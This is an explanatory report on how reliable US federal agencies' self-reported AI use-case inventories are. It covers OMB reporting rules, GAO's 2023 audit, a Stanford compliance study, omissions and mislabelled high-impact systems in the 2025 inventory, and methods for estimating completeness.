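# Reliability of self-reported inventories of government AI systems

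## What an AI inventory is and how its reliability can be tested

An AI inventory, which some governments call a register, is a list that a public body makes of the artificial intelligence it uses. Most US federal agencies have to keep one, and California, New York City, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have their own versions. The federal lists count use cases, each of which is a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so one product can have several entries. If an agency uses a text-reading model to sort mail in one office and screen benefit claims in another, it has two use cases, which may carry very different risks.

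Governments publish these lists mainly so that the public can see when, how and why agencies use AI, as Anex-Ries explains in *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories* (2024). The lists also help agencies manage their systems. An agency head cannot check whether a system complies with the law, or switch it off, without knowing that it exists, and agencies with similar problems can borrow one another's tools. Since 2024, agencies have also used the federal inventory to report whether their high-risk systems have safeguards such as testing and a way to appeal.

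Each agency compiles its own inventory. A Chief AI Officer, a senior official designated by the agency head, maintains it but relies on the offices that run the systems for its contents. Those offices know their software best. They also decide first whether a tool counts as AI and whether it is high-risk, and a high-risk label brings them extra work, including a longer form. Errors can therefore come from honest mistakes or from a wish to avoid that work.

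### From the program office to the public list

Suppose a benefits agency runs a model that flags claims as possibly fraudulent. Once a year, the program office that runs the model must answer a request for information from headquarters, known as a data call. The form comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the inventory rules and collects the lists. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 general fields, though not every entry needs all of them. The program office names the use case, describes the problem it addresses and the outputs it produces, gives the vendor and start date, and reports whether the model handles personal information. It also classifies the use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. Under the guidance, agencies unsure whether to report a use should "err on the side of inclusion".

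Not every use of AI needs its own inventory entry. OMB named 20 everyday uses that an agency can report once for the whole organisation, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents, generating code and unlocking phones by face. The fraud model is not one of these uses, and a high-impact use needs its own entry whatever the product. Basic and applied research is excluded unless its purpose is to develop an AI application for the agency, it already influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has agreed to move it into operations.

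The most important question on the form is the multiple-choice question "Is the AI use case high-impact?" If the office answers yes and the model is fully deployed, it must answer nine more questions on matters such as testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safes and appeals. If it answers no, it skips all nine, so a wrong "no" hides both the risk and the state of the safeguards.

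For the 2025 round, agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025, and OMB said it would check them against its required data fields. The instructions do not call for anyone outside the agency to compare an entry with the software it describes. Each agency then had to post a public version on its website by January 28, 2026. An agency may withhold a use case if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, for instance if a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold a use case because the system is not public-facing, or to conceal inefficiency, lawbreaking or error, or to avoid embarrassment.

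### The US rules since 2020

*Executive Order 13960* (Trump, 2020) first required federal agencies to prepare an annual inventory of their current and planned AI use cases, excluding classified and sensitive ones, and to publish it within 120 days of finishing it. Within the same 120 days, agencies had to plan how to bring any AI that conflicted with the order into compliance or retire it. The order exempted the Department of Defense, agencies wholly within the Intelligence Community, and independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also excluded AI in national security systems, research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

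The Chief Information Officers Council, a body of agencies' technology heads, was responsible for the format and issued guidance and a template in October 2021. Congress wrote the duty into law with the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. The Act's inventory section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, directs OMB to require a list from each agency head for five years, until about early 2028. The Department of Defense is exempt from this requirement too.

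In March 2024 OMB tied the inventory to specific safeguards. Its memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (M-24-10) required minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, and listed categories of AI presumed to fall under one label or the other. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) then had agencies enter the label in the inventory and answer questions about the practices. It also asked for public aggregate figures on the uses that agencies withheld and on the Defense Department's uses. The 2025 instructions do not ask for these figures, so outsiders can no longer count on knowing even how many uses are withheld.

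After returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order behind M-24-10. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the repeal did not address what agencies had already done under the order. That April, OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo merged the two risk labels into one, "high-impact", kept the annual inventory, and gave agencies until April 2026 to document their safeguards. It covers the independent regulators that the 2020 order had left out, but the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community still do not have to list individual use cases. The Commerce Department's inventory took the name *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory* after an executive order of September 29, 2026, but the duty it describes has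 not changed.

### High-impact and presumed high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
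- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information.

Having a human in charge of the final decision does not in itself take a use out of the definition.

The memo then lists 15 categories presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, the detection of fraud against government services, and hiring, pay and dismissal in federal jobs. The invented fraud model clearly falls into the fraud category. An official can still decide that the model does not meet the definition if they notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the officer can reverse that decision at any time.

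It is less clear who else learns of such a decision. The body of Vought's memo requires the Chief AI Officer to give these determinations to OMB on request, but the table at the end requires agencies to report them every year. The memo also calls for a public summary of each one. The 2025 reporting instructions give steps and a deadline for waivers, the written decisions that excuse a high-impact system from particular safeguards, but not for determinations. In 2024, OMB set a deadline for agencies to report and publish both waivers and determinations.

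The words "principal basis" leave agencies room for judgment. Under a footnote in the memo, AI can form part of a process in a high-impact category without being high-impact, if the decision does not mainly rest on its output. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied the definition to hiring in its memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It found that tools that support the evaluation of applicants, or quality control before a job offer, likely fall outside the label, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Two agencies could therefore classify the same screening tool differently and both cite the rules in support.

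### Five errors

The most obvious error in an inventory is a missing system. An agency may also fail to report an inventory at all. *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a May 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported an inventory.

An inventory can also include entries that do not belong. In the first government-wide audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two inventories contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Such mistakes are easy to make. GAO noted that two recent federal statutes define AI differently. OMB's current rules do not exclude any system for being too simple, but they do exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so whether a claims-sorting tool counts may depend on whether anyone trained it on data.

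An inventory can also give a real system the wrong risk label. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general, the agency's independent auditor, called for better classification of high-impact uses (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). Fields can also be blank or false, such as a "yes" to an impact assessment that nobody carried out. Entries may be out of date because agencies need to renew the list only once a year. Between updates, a pilot may go into daily use, a vendor may swap the model, or the office may drop the tool.

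For tracking high-risk AI, omitting or mislabelling a system is a more serious error than listing a surplus one, because readers may miss the system entirely, whereas a surplus entry only wastes their time. This is a good argument for OMB's advice to include doubtful cases.

### Completeness and accuracy

Two ratios put numbers on this. Completeness measures the list against the world:

> completeness = real systems on the list ÷ systems that should be on the list

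Accuracy measures the list against itself. In its simplest form it is the share of valid entries:

> valid entries = entries that belong on the list ÷ all entries

A hypothetical department runs 100 AI systems, 20 of them high-risk, and the rules require it to list them all. Its inventory has 70 entries, of which 60 are distinct AI systems and 10 are duplicates or tools that are not AI. The inventory labels 6 of the 20 high-risk systems as high-risk. Its completeness is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. The share of valid entries is 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%. The share of high-risk systems that readers can identify as high-risk is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

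The 86% can overstate the inventory's accuracy, because a valid entry can still describe its system wrongly. If 12 of the 60 valid entries contained a false answer, only 48 of the 70 entries, or 69%, would be fully accurate.

The 14 hidden high-risk systems may be missing from the list or mislabeled on it. If the department leaves out high-risk systems as often as any others, 8 of the 20 are missing and 6 are mislabeled. An auditor could find the 6 mislabeled systems by studying the entries closely, but would need sources outside the list to find the 8 missing ones.

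Nobody can calculate an inventory's completeness from the inventory alone, because it doesn't show how many systems it should contain. Growth in the number of entries doesn't show that completeness has improved, either. The federal inventory rose from 1,757 use cases in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, across 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies may be using more AI, reporting it better, or both, and if use grew faster than reporting, completeness fell. Completeness also depends on which systems the rules require agencies to list, so an inventory can be legally complete and still omit military AI, intelligence AI and most research.

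### Four tests

A desk check examines the list itself for blank fields, duplicates and invalid answers. For its 2023 audit, GAO compared the inventories with the 2021 guidance, ran electronic tests for obvious errors, and reviewed written responses from officials who knew the data. This takes little enough work to do for the whole government at once, but it cannot find systems missing from the list or distinguish a false "yes" from a true one.

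In a file review, the auditor picks an entry from the inventory and asks for the documents behind it. For high-impact AI, M-25-21 requires a documented impact assessment, with an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. If the agency cannot produce the file, that is itself a finding. Because the auditor draws the sample from the inventory, a file review will rarely uncover systems the inventory omits.

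A canvass asks every office or employee, not only the technology office, what AI tools they use. It can find software that a business unit bought itself or that staff adopted on their own. It still relies on self-reporting, so it misses tools that people don't recognise as AI or are unwilling to mention.

A cross-check compares the inventory with records that exist for other reasons, such as contracts, privacy assessments or documents that come out in litigation. Its advantage is that it does not depend on the people who filled in the inventory form. The form's questions can make the matching easier or harder. In 2024 OMB asked for the identification numbers of the contracts behind a system. In 2025 it asked for the vendor's name instead, along with the name of any system that holds a security authorisation and a link to any public privacy assessment. Matches must be interpreted carefully,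 because a contract is evidence that an agency bought something but not that anyone uses it.

| Error | Desk check | File review | Canvass | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing system | No | Rarely, by accident | Yes, if staff recognise it as AI | Yes, if it left a record |
| Entry that does not belong | Duplicates and obvious cases | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Wrong risk label | Only if the description contradicts it | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if the records show how staff use the system |
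| Blank or false field | Blank fields, few false ones | Yes | Seldom | Yes, for facts in the records |
| Entry out of date | Only against an earlier list | Yes, if the files are current | Yes | Often |

A cross-check can also give a rough estimate of completeness without a full count. Suppose contract records show that the imaginary department uses 30 AI systems, and 18 of them are in its inventory. The estimate for the whole department is then 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, provided that systems with contracts are as likely to be listed as systems without. That is a big assumption, because free chatbots and tools that staff built themselves have no contracts, and if offices also forget to report them, the true figure is lower.

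## The first government-wide audit of US federal inventories

In April 2022, GAO began the first audit of AI inventories across the US government, and published the results in December 2023 as GAO-24-105980. GAO mostly checked the inventories on paper and did not search for systems that agencies had left off.

The audit covered 23 large civilian agencies. GAO left out the Department of Defense because it had recently reported on that department's AI. Twenty of the 23 agencies had sent OMB inventories for fiscal year 2022, which listed 1,241 current and planned use cases in total. The other three, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration, reported that they had no AI to list.

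NASA and the Commerce Department supplied 675 of the entries, more than half. GAO classified 626 entries under science, including a Commerce tool that counts seabirds in drone photographs. It classified only 81 under national security, defence and law enforcement, and another 81 under health care. About half the list therefore came from science, where AI is seldom used to make decisions about individual people.

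### How GAO tested the lists

GAO assessed the inventories against the Chief Information Officers Council's 2021 guidance. The form was much shorter then, with five required sections: the name of the use case and the office responsible for it, a contact person, a summary of up to 200 words, the life-cycle stage, and whether the agency wanted to keep the entry off its public list. None of these sections covered risk, so GAO could not check whether agencies had recognised their high-risk systems.

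Agencies had to choose one of four answers for the life-cycle stage: planned, or in production for less than six months, less than a year, or more than a year. The auditors went through each inventory and noted blank fields, answers outside the permitted choices, and entries that the guidance excluded. They also ran electronic tests and questioned officials in writing and in meetings.

Some findings came only from those exchanges. For example, State Department officials told GAO that the department had listed 15 use cases it later decided were not AI. An electronic test would have passed those entries if all their fields were filled in.

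GAO called an inventory comprehensive if the agency had given all the required information for every use case it listed. An agency could therefore meet this standard even if it left out most of its AI systems.

### What the auditors found

Five of the 20 inventories (25%) were comprehensive in this sense. The other 15 had gaps or inaccuracies. Thirteen agencies left out required information, such as the office responsible or a contact person. Nine used their own life-cycle stages, and nine listed research projects they should have excluded. Commerce, Energy, NASA and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) repeated use-case names, and eight entries matched others in both name and summary.

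| Finding | Entries | Share of all 1,241 |
|---|---|---|
| No life-cycle stage | 346 | 28% |
| Life-cycle stage outside the permitted answers | 151 | 12% |
| Research and development that the rules excluded | 277 | 22% |
| State Department entries that were not AI | 15 | 1% |
| Not disclosed to the public | 353 | 28% |

Gaps in the life-cycle field make it hard to tell how much AI the government was running. Agencies marked 228 use cases as in production. Another 497 had no stage or one outside the template, so even if all the other stages were correct, the number in production could have been anywhere from 228 to 725, or 18% to 58% of the list. At least 277 entries were research projects that did not belong on the list, so at most 78% of the entries were valid.

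The 353 undisclosed entries were not all secret. GAO counted a use case as public only if the agency had explicitly marked it as releasable, and treated a blank answer as a no. It counted all 117 of the Energy Department's entries as undisclosed, even though it also credited the department with publishing its inventory. In its reply, the department promised to fill in the missing answers about release. About a third of the undisclosed entries may therefore have been counted that way only because an answer was left blank.

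GAO judged the data good enough to give "a general idea" of how many use cases agencies had reported. That is a fair reading of the audit's results, but they can't be used to estimate how many use cases agencies actually had.

### The reasons agencies gave

Agencies blamed staff mistakes, different readings of the instructions, and the expectation that a project would soon move to another stage. USAID said its staff had included research projects by mistake. The agency compiled its first inventory through emails and interviews, but has since switched to a single survey with clearer instructions. State said it had listed research projects because it expected them to go into use later.

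The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave the most detailed defence. It had entered "FDA approved" as the life-cycle stage of a use case, meaning that the Food and Drug Administration had approved the product. VA said that none of the four permitted answers was accurate and the template had no "other" option, so it had to choose between a wrong label, a blank and a correct label of its own. It added that OMB had accepted the submission. GAO replied that agencies had been instructed to pick from the list and had a separate column for comments.

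Medical software can fit poorly into a scheme based on months in production, but "FDA approved" describes a regulator's decision about a product, so a reader still cannot tell whether any VA hospital uses it. If OMB did accept the entry, as the department said, the office collecting the lists was not enforcing its own template.

The rule on research was harder to follow. The 2020 executive order excluded research and development outright, but the Council's guidance let agencies list a research project if it had produced something for the agency, such as a paper, or if the agency had deployed the results or planned to. GAO's draft report faulted Veterans Affairs for listing health research. The department pointed to a scenario in the official FAQ, and GAO withdrew that finding. Since GAO's auditors misread the rule at first, some of the other agencies' errors were probably honest mistakes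 too.

NASA's inventory depended heavily on individual staff. In its reply to GAO, the agency said it "relies on its AI practitioners to report faithfully" through a web tool, and warned that some of the requested information might not exist. It only partly agreed to fix its inventory.

### What the desk check could not show

The five agencies that passed were the Department of Education (one entry), the Office of Personnel Management (three), the Justice Department (four), the Social Security Administration (five), and the National Science Foundation (six). Together they had 19 entries, less than 2% of the total. Filling in every field is easier on a short list, although the Environmental Protection Agency failed with only four entries.

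The Justice Department is the clearest example of the limits of this test. It listed four use cases, a very small number for a department that includes the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal prisons. GAO found that the four entries were properly filled in, but it did not compare the list with contracts, privacy assessments or any other outside record, so the audit could not show whether use cases were missing.

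Later counts show how unsteady these lists were. In a 2025 report on generative AI, GAO gave the number of use cases that several of the same agencies had reported for 2023 and 2024. Set beside the audit's figures for 2022, they look like this:

| Agency | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 33 | 18 |
| State Department | 71 | 31 | 51 |
| General Services Administration | 18 | 0 | 24 |
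| National Science Foundation (passed in 2022) | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Office of Personnel Management (passed in 2022) | 3 | 4 | 2 |

NASA's inventory shrank by more than nine-tenths in a year, but its use of AI did not fall that much. NASA was one of the agencies that had listed research that the rules excluded, and it probably removed those projects. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, went from 18 entries to none and then to 24, and the National Science Foundation showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. Real changes in use may explain some of this, but changes in the rules and in how agencies read them probably explain more. GAO found that the total across the 11 agencies in the 2025 report rose from 571 to 1,110 in one year.

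GAO also accepted reports from HUD and the Small Business Administration that they had no AI use cases, and it made no recommendation to either. The Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

### A search for missing inventories

Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) had already looked beyond the inventories. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* examined how well the government had carried out two executive orders and one statute on AI. They first released their findings in December 2022, a year before GAO reported, and published them in a conference paper the following August.

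They first divided the three laws into 45 separate requirements. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that the government had met each one, interpreting vague wording in the agencies' favor. They could confirm that it had met about a quarter. It had missed the deadline on seven, and for 26, more than half, the public evidence was inconclusive.

For the inventories, the audit started with a directory of 278 federal agencies and excluded the military, intelligence and independent regulatory bodies that the 2020 order exempted, leaving 220. It searched for each agency's inventory in four places: the web address that the rules prescribed, the web generally, the agency's own site, and the publication library on the government's AI website. Agencies should have posted their inventories by March 2022, at least seven months before the search.

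Of the 220 agencies, 168 (76%) were not covered by any inventory. This figure alone proves little, because many small agencies may have had no AI, and the rules did not say whether such agencies had to publish anything. Lawrence and colleagues therefore looked at two narrower groups. Among the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 78 (62%) had no inventory. Among the 49 that an earlier survey had found to be using AI, 23 (47%) had none.

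That last result is much stronger evidence of under-reporting. The survey had looked for AI at 142 major departments and agencies. It was done for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The survey was about three years old, so a few agencies might have dropped their tools. But it counted only machine learning, a narrower category than the one in the executive order, and AI use had probably grown since. According to the audit, the survey therefore probably understates the number of agencies that should have reported.

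The survey listed HUD as a user of AI, but the department posted a statement that it had no relevant use cases. GAO later recorded the same answer. The department may have stopped using the tool or considered it exempt, but GAO's report contains no explanation.

The Stanford team also found systems missing from inventories that agencies had published:

- Customs and Border Protection matches travellers' faces at the border with a system called the Traveler Verification Service. It had published six privacy assessments covering its biometric entry and exit checks and built a public website about the technology. The system was not in the inventory of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security.
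- The Energy Department listed 45 use cases from three offices. Its fossil energy office, which was not one of them, had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020.
- The US Geological Survey supplied 55 of the Interior Department's 65 entries. Some appeared to be joint projects with sister agencies that had listed nothing.

The face-matching system is the most serious of these omissions, because it affects individual travellers and the agency left it out of the inventory even though it had made no secret of the system. The Energy case is weaker evidence of an omission, because many of the 60 projects may have been research, which the rules excluded, and the claim about them came from promotional material.

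The two studies also report different sizes for some lists. Lawrence and colleagues counted 49 use cases in Commerce's public inventory, while GAO counted 266 that the department had marked as releasable in its submission to OMB. The gap may come from different dates or from research projects that Commerce left out of the public version.

### Capacity, leadership or unclear rules

Lawrence and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a lack of bureaucratic capacity. In their view, agencies had too few staff, too little technical expertise and no senior officials committed to the work. Vague rules made this worse by leaving each agency to decide what counted as AI and whether a bureau should report separately from its department.

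The evidence for vague rules is the most direct. One of the executive orders required certain agencies to publish plans for regulating AI, but nobody had published a list of those agencies. The Stanford researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee, received no answer, and made their own list of 41 agencies. They found plans from five, one of which contained the word "None" in every section. Part of the reason, GAO later found, was that the White House science office said it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies in the audit but had no record of notifying them, and some agencies did not know they were on the list.

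The evidence that agencies lacked capacity is more indirect. The study measured what agencies published, not their staffing or skills, so it cannot distinguish agencies that were unable to comply from those that gave the task low priority. It also notes other possible motives. Officials may have doubted that orders issued late in a president's term would last, or they may have put more effort into reporting where AI was central to their work and helped them win funding. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplied 36 of Commerce's 49 public entries and received more money for AI.

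Events after December 2022 support the leadership explanation. By the time the conference paper appeared, eight agencies, including HUD, Treasury and Transportation, had posted an inventory or explained why they had none. A few months is enough time for a senior official to respond to bad publicity by assigning someone to the job, but not to build a technical workforce. Almost all the agencies that responded were large ones over which OMB has extra financial authority, which the paper interprets as a sign that White House pressure works.

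### GAO's 35 recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen were for agencies to complete their inventories and bring them into line with the instructions. Ten concerned plans to retire existing AI or make it comply with the 2020 order, and four concerned plans for regulating AI. The remaining six, to OMB, the White House science office and the Office of Personnel Management, concerned guidance and the AI workforce.

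Ten agencies agreed with their recommendations, three agreed in part, and four took no position. OMB and the science office each rejected one recommendation. OMB argued that it no longer needed to publish a timetable for its AI guidance because President Biden's October 2023 executive order already contained one. GAO accepted this. The science office objected that the order on regulating AI did not require it to tell agencies that it had designated them. GAO answered that agencies "cannot be expected to know their status unless it is communicated to them".

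Several agencies asked for quick closure, saying they had already fixed the problem. Veterans Affairs wrote in November 2023 that its new inventory contained all the required information and that a working group had approved it. Its compliance office, which was independent of the AI programme's staff, also checked submissions before they went to OMB. When the department finally handed over the 2023 inventory, GAO found that required information was still missing. GAO reached the same conclusion about Homeland Security's inventory.

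By August 2024 GAO had closed four of the 35 recommendations. These concerned OMB's timetable, two tasks for the Office of Personnel Management on temporary job placements, and the Transportation Department's plan for regulating AI. All 15 recommendations on inventories were still open. Transportation had submitted a list that followed the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not supply it. Health and Human Services and Labor had sent no update, while State and Treasury were waiting for OMB's next set of rules. The Energy Department had first promised a corrected list by March 2024 but had since moved the date to the end of December.

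These delays changed what the agencies had to fix. GAO had asked them to follow the "provided instructions", but OMB replaced those instructions in 2024 and again in 2025, with longer forms and new questions about risk. An agency could therefore satisfy the recommendation without correcting its 2022 entries. Checking entries before releasing them is useful under any version of the form, and in 2026 GAO was still asking the Internal Revenue Service, a bureau of the Treasury, to set up a full process for this.

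## The 2025 US federal inventory and its high-impact entries

The inventory grew much longer as OMB introduced longer forms in 2024 and 2025. OMB published the combined 2025 list of 3,611 use cases in April 2026. Agencies labelled 445 of them (12%) high-impact, including 215 from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to Government Executive.

Most of the entries describe AI that agencies were not yet using in their daily work or had stopped using. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which draws on OMB's file, lists 1,479 uses in development or acquisition, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. Retired uses appear because OMB requires agencies to list a discontinued use for one more year. The remaining 338 entries fall under none of these stages, so the number of deployed uses could be from 1,040 to 1,378, or 29% to 38% of the list.

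Sources disagree on how many agencies took part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) and AI Analytics both count 41, while Government Executive refers to 56 "submitting agencies" without explaining the figure. The 15 extra agencies are probably ones that submitted something to OMB but listed no individual uses. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only the common commercial products that its staff use.

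News reports also disagree on growth. Government Executive reported an increase of 105% on 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but they use different totals for 2024. OMB's first combined list had 1,757 uses and was incomplete because several agencies had missed the deadline. The updated list had 2,133, as FedScoop reported. The 2025 total is 105% higher than the first figure and 69% higher than the second. The 69% increase is the fairer comparison because the 2025 list also includes agencies that reported late, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which first posted its list on February 10, 2026, almost two weeks after the deadline.

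### Growth in reporting and growth in use

NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase since 2024. Its list grew from 18 uses to 425, an increase of 407, out of 1,478 across the government. NASA spokesperson Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that the agency had reported more fully, because of changes in the requirements and feedback on its 2024 list, and had included research and development projects that it previously left out. Dooren said there had been no major change in NASA's strategy or use of AI.

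| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 33 | 18 | 425 |
| Commerce Department | 285 | 49 | 57 | under 314 |
| Justice Department | 4 | 15 | 241 | 314 |
| Whole inventory | 1,241 | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |

The 2022 column comes from GAO's audit and includes entries that were not public. The later totals cover public lists, so the apparent fall in 2023 is partly due to a change in what was counted.

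NASA's description of its list changed along with the numbers. NASA's *AI Inventory* (2024) covered projects that used AI tools developed in-house, while NASA's *AI Inventory* (2026) describes projects that use AI for research and to create tools and models for the public benefit. At a research agency, many projects could be classified under OMB's rules as either excluded research or work on an AI application for the agency itself.

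The Energy Department has the same difficulty. It reported 340 uses in 2025, up 330%, which implies about 79 in 2024. It had also reported a jump in 2023, which it attributed to clearer rules on research, and then a fall in 2024. Between 2024 and 2025, the government's list grew by 51% excluding NASA, and by about 40% excluding both NASA and Energy. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest list in both years but added only 176 entries, although Government Executive credited it with driving the growth.

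The apparent drop in Commerce's total, from 285 in 2022 to 49 in 2023, may reflect a change in the source of the count rather than a change in AI use. The Stanford researchers had already found 49 uses in Commerce's public list in late 2022, so that list may not have shrunk at all. Commerce later revised the list to add more of its bureaus, but FedScoop found that the total hardly changed. The revised list also lacked required information, such as each use's stage. Commerce's inventory page gives no total for 2025, but the department was not among the five agencies with the longest lists, the shortest of which was Justice's, with 314 entries.

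The Department of Justice (2025) reported 241 AI uses for 2024, a rise of 1,507% in a year. The increase came largely from asking more people, through a data call to all 42 of the department's components. A department does not multiply its AI systems by 16 in a year, so the earlier lists must have left many out. That probably includes the four-entry list that passed GAO's audit.

VA's total rose much faster than the number of AI uses it had deployed. MeriTalk reported that VA's list grew 60%, from 229 entries in 2024 to 367 in 2025. But the new list included 72 retired uses and 136 still in development or acquisition. Only 138 were deployed, up 6% from 130 a year earlier according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026).

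Some of the growth across government is surely real. When GAO reviewed the inventories of 11 agencies, it found that uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The increase made up nearly half of all the uses those agencies added. Better reporting probably contributed, but generative AI was new to most offices, so they had few older systems to have missed in earlier inventories. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that better reporting, new uses and NASA probably all contributed to the 2025 increase.

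Even NASA's much longer list appears to lack an important system. At a conference in May 2026, Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of NASA's Johnson Space Center, described an AI agent called Holy Grail. NASA had deployed it to help judge whether Artemis II, a mission that carried four astronauts, was ready to fly. According to FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*, the tool searches ten datasets and summarises the information relevant to the launch decision, which people still make. NASA updated its inventory on May 14, but no entry contains the name "Holy Grail" or "Luna", the platform the tool runs on. The tool may be listed under another name. If not, NASA left out a working tool that bears on astronauts' safety while listing hundreds of early-stage projects.

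The inventory also goes out of date quickly. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026, but FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that its Chief AI Officer, Katie Noyes, later said it had 139 approved uses. An approved tool is not necessarily in use yet, and the FBI said it would add the new entries to the next annual inventory. The rules allow this, but readers of the January list may see less than half of what the bureau has approved.

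The total is therefore a reasonable measure of how much agencies disclose, but a poor measure of adoption. Brookings counted 21 agencies with entries in 2023 and 41 in 2025, nine of them for the first time, so the practice of disclosure has spread. Measuring adoption requires comparing deployed uses across years at a single agency that has kept the same rules on what to list, and few agencies have kept their rules the same.

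### Everyday office software

The 3,611 entries also omit, by design, the 20 everyday uses that agencies can report collectively in a separate table. OMB considered individual entries for every instance "impracticable". The trade commission's table has 11 rows, each giving only the use, the product and a range of 1 to 100 users or licences. Nine rows name Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for tasks such as drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code.

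This saves agencies much repetitive work and probably makes the main list more useful. Brookings found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses, occasionally several times, while others had not listed them at all. The separate table also gives some idea of scale, which the main list does not. For example, the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a file with estimated licence counts for each category.

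The table doesn't show the purpose of each use. Drafting a newsletter and drafting a letter that refuses someone a benefit could both come under "first drafts of documents". A high-impact use still needs its own entry, but the agency first has to recognise it as high-impact. The table also doesn't record whether the tool handles personal information or what safeguards it has.

This gap matters because the tools are so widely available. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A deployment of that size can be listed in the separate table without being counted in the 3,611.

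Agencies have not used the option consistently. Government Executive found 102 entries in the main list that involve a version of Copilot. As a result, an agency that gives Copilot several entries can appear to use more AI than one that puts it in the separate table, even if their staff use it in the same way.

### Which agencies label their AI high-impact

The share of uses labeled high-impact ranges from less than 1% at some large agencies to more than half at VA. The figures below come from AI Analytics' count of OMB's file.

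| Agency | High-impact uses | All uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| State | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Treasury | 4 | 129 | 3% |
| Agriculture | 4 | 162 | 2% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |
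| Whole inventory | 445 | 3,611 | 12% |

Without VA, the share falls to 7%. Commerce and the General Services Administration left the high-impact category out of their inventories, so the 445 can't include any of their systems, even if some would qualify.

The variation partly reflects differences in agencies' work. VA runs the country's largest integrated health network, and its spokesperson said a large share of its uses are AI-enabled medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025). OMB presumes medical devices are high-impact. NASA attributed its low count to the large share of research projects in its inventory.

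HHS had four AI uses with a risk label in 2024, and none of them has the high-impact label in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* One is a system from the contractor Palantir that extracts information from notices about parents and guardians whose children were separated from them. HHS had called it "safety-impacting". In 2025 the department acknowledged that the use was presumed high-impact but decided that it did not qualify, because the tool only extracts data points and its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions.

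Another of the four tools sorted reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. According to its 2024 entry, it would recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry has a new title and lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If the department removed the ranking function, dropping the label may have been justified. If it only changed the description, a tool that affects which children get help first has formally lost its safeguards. The inventory does not show which happened, and HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

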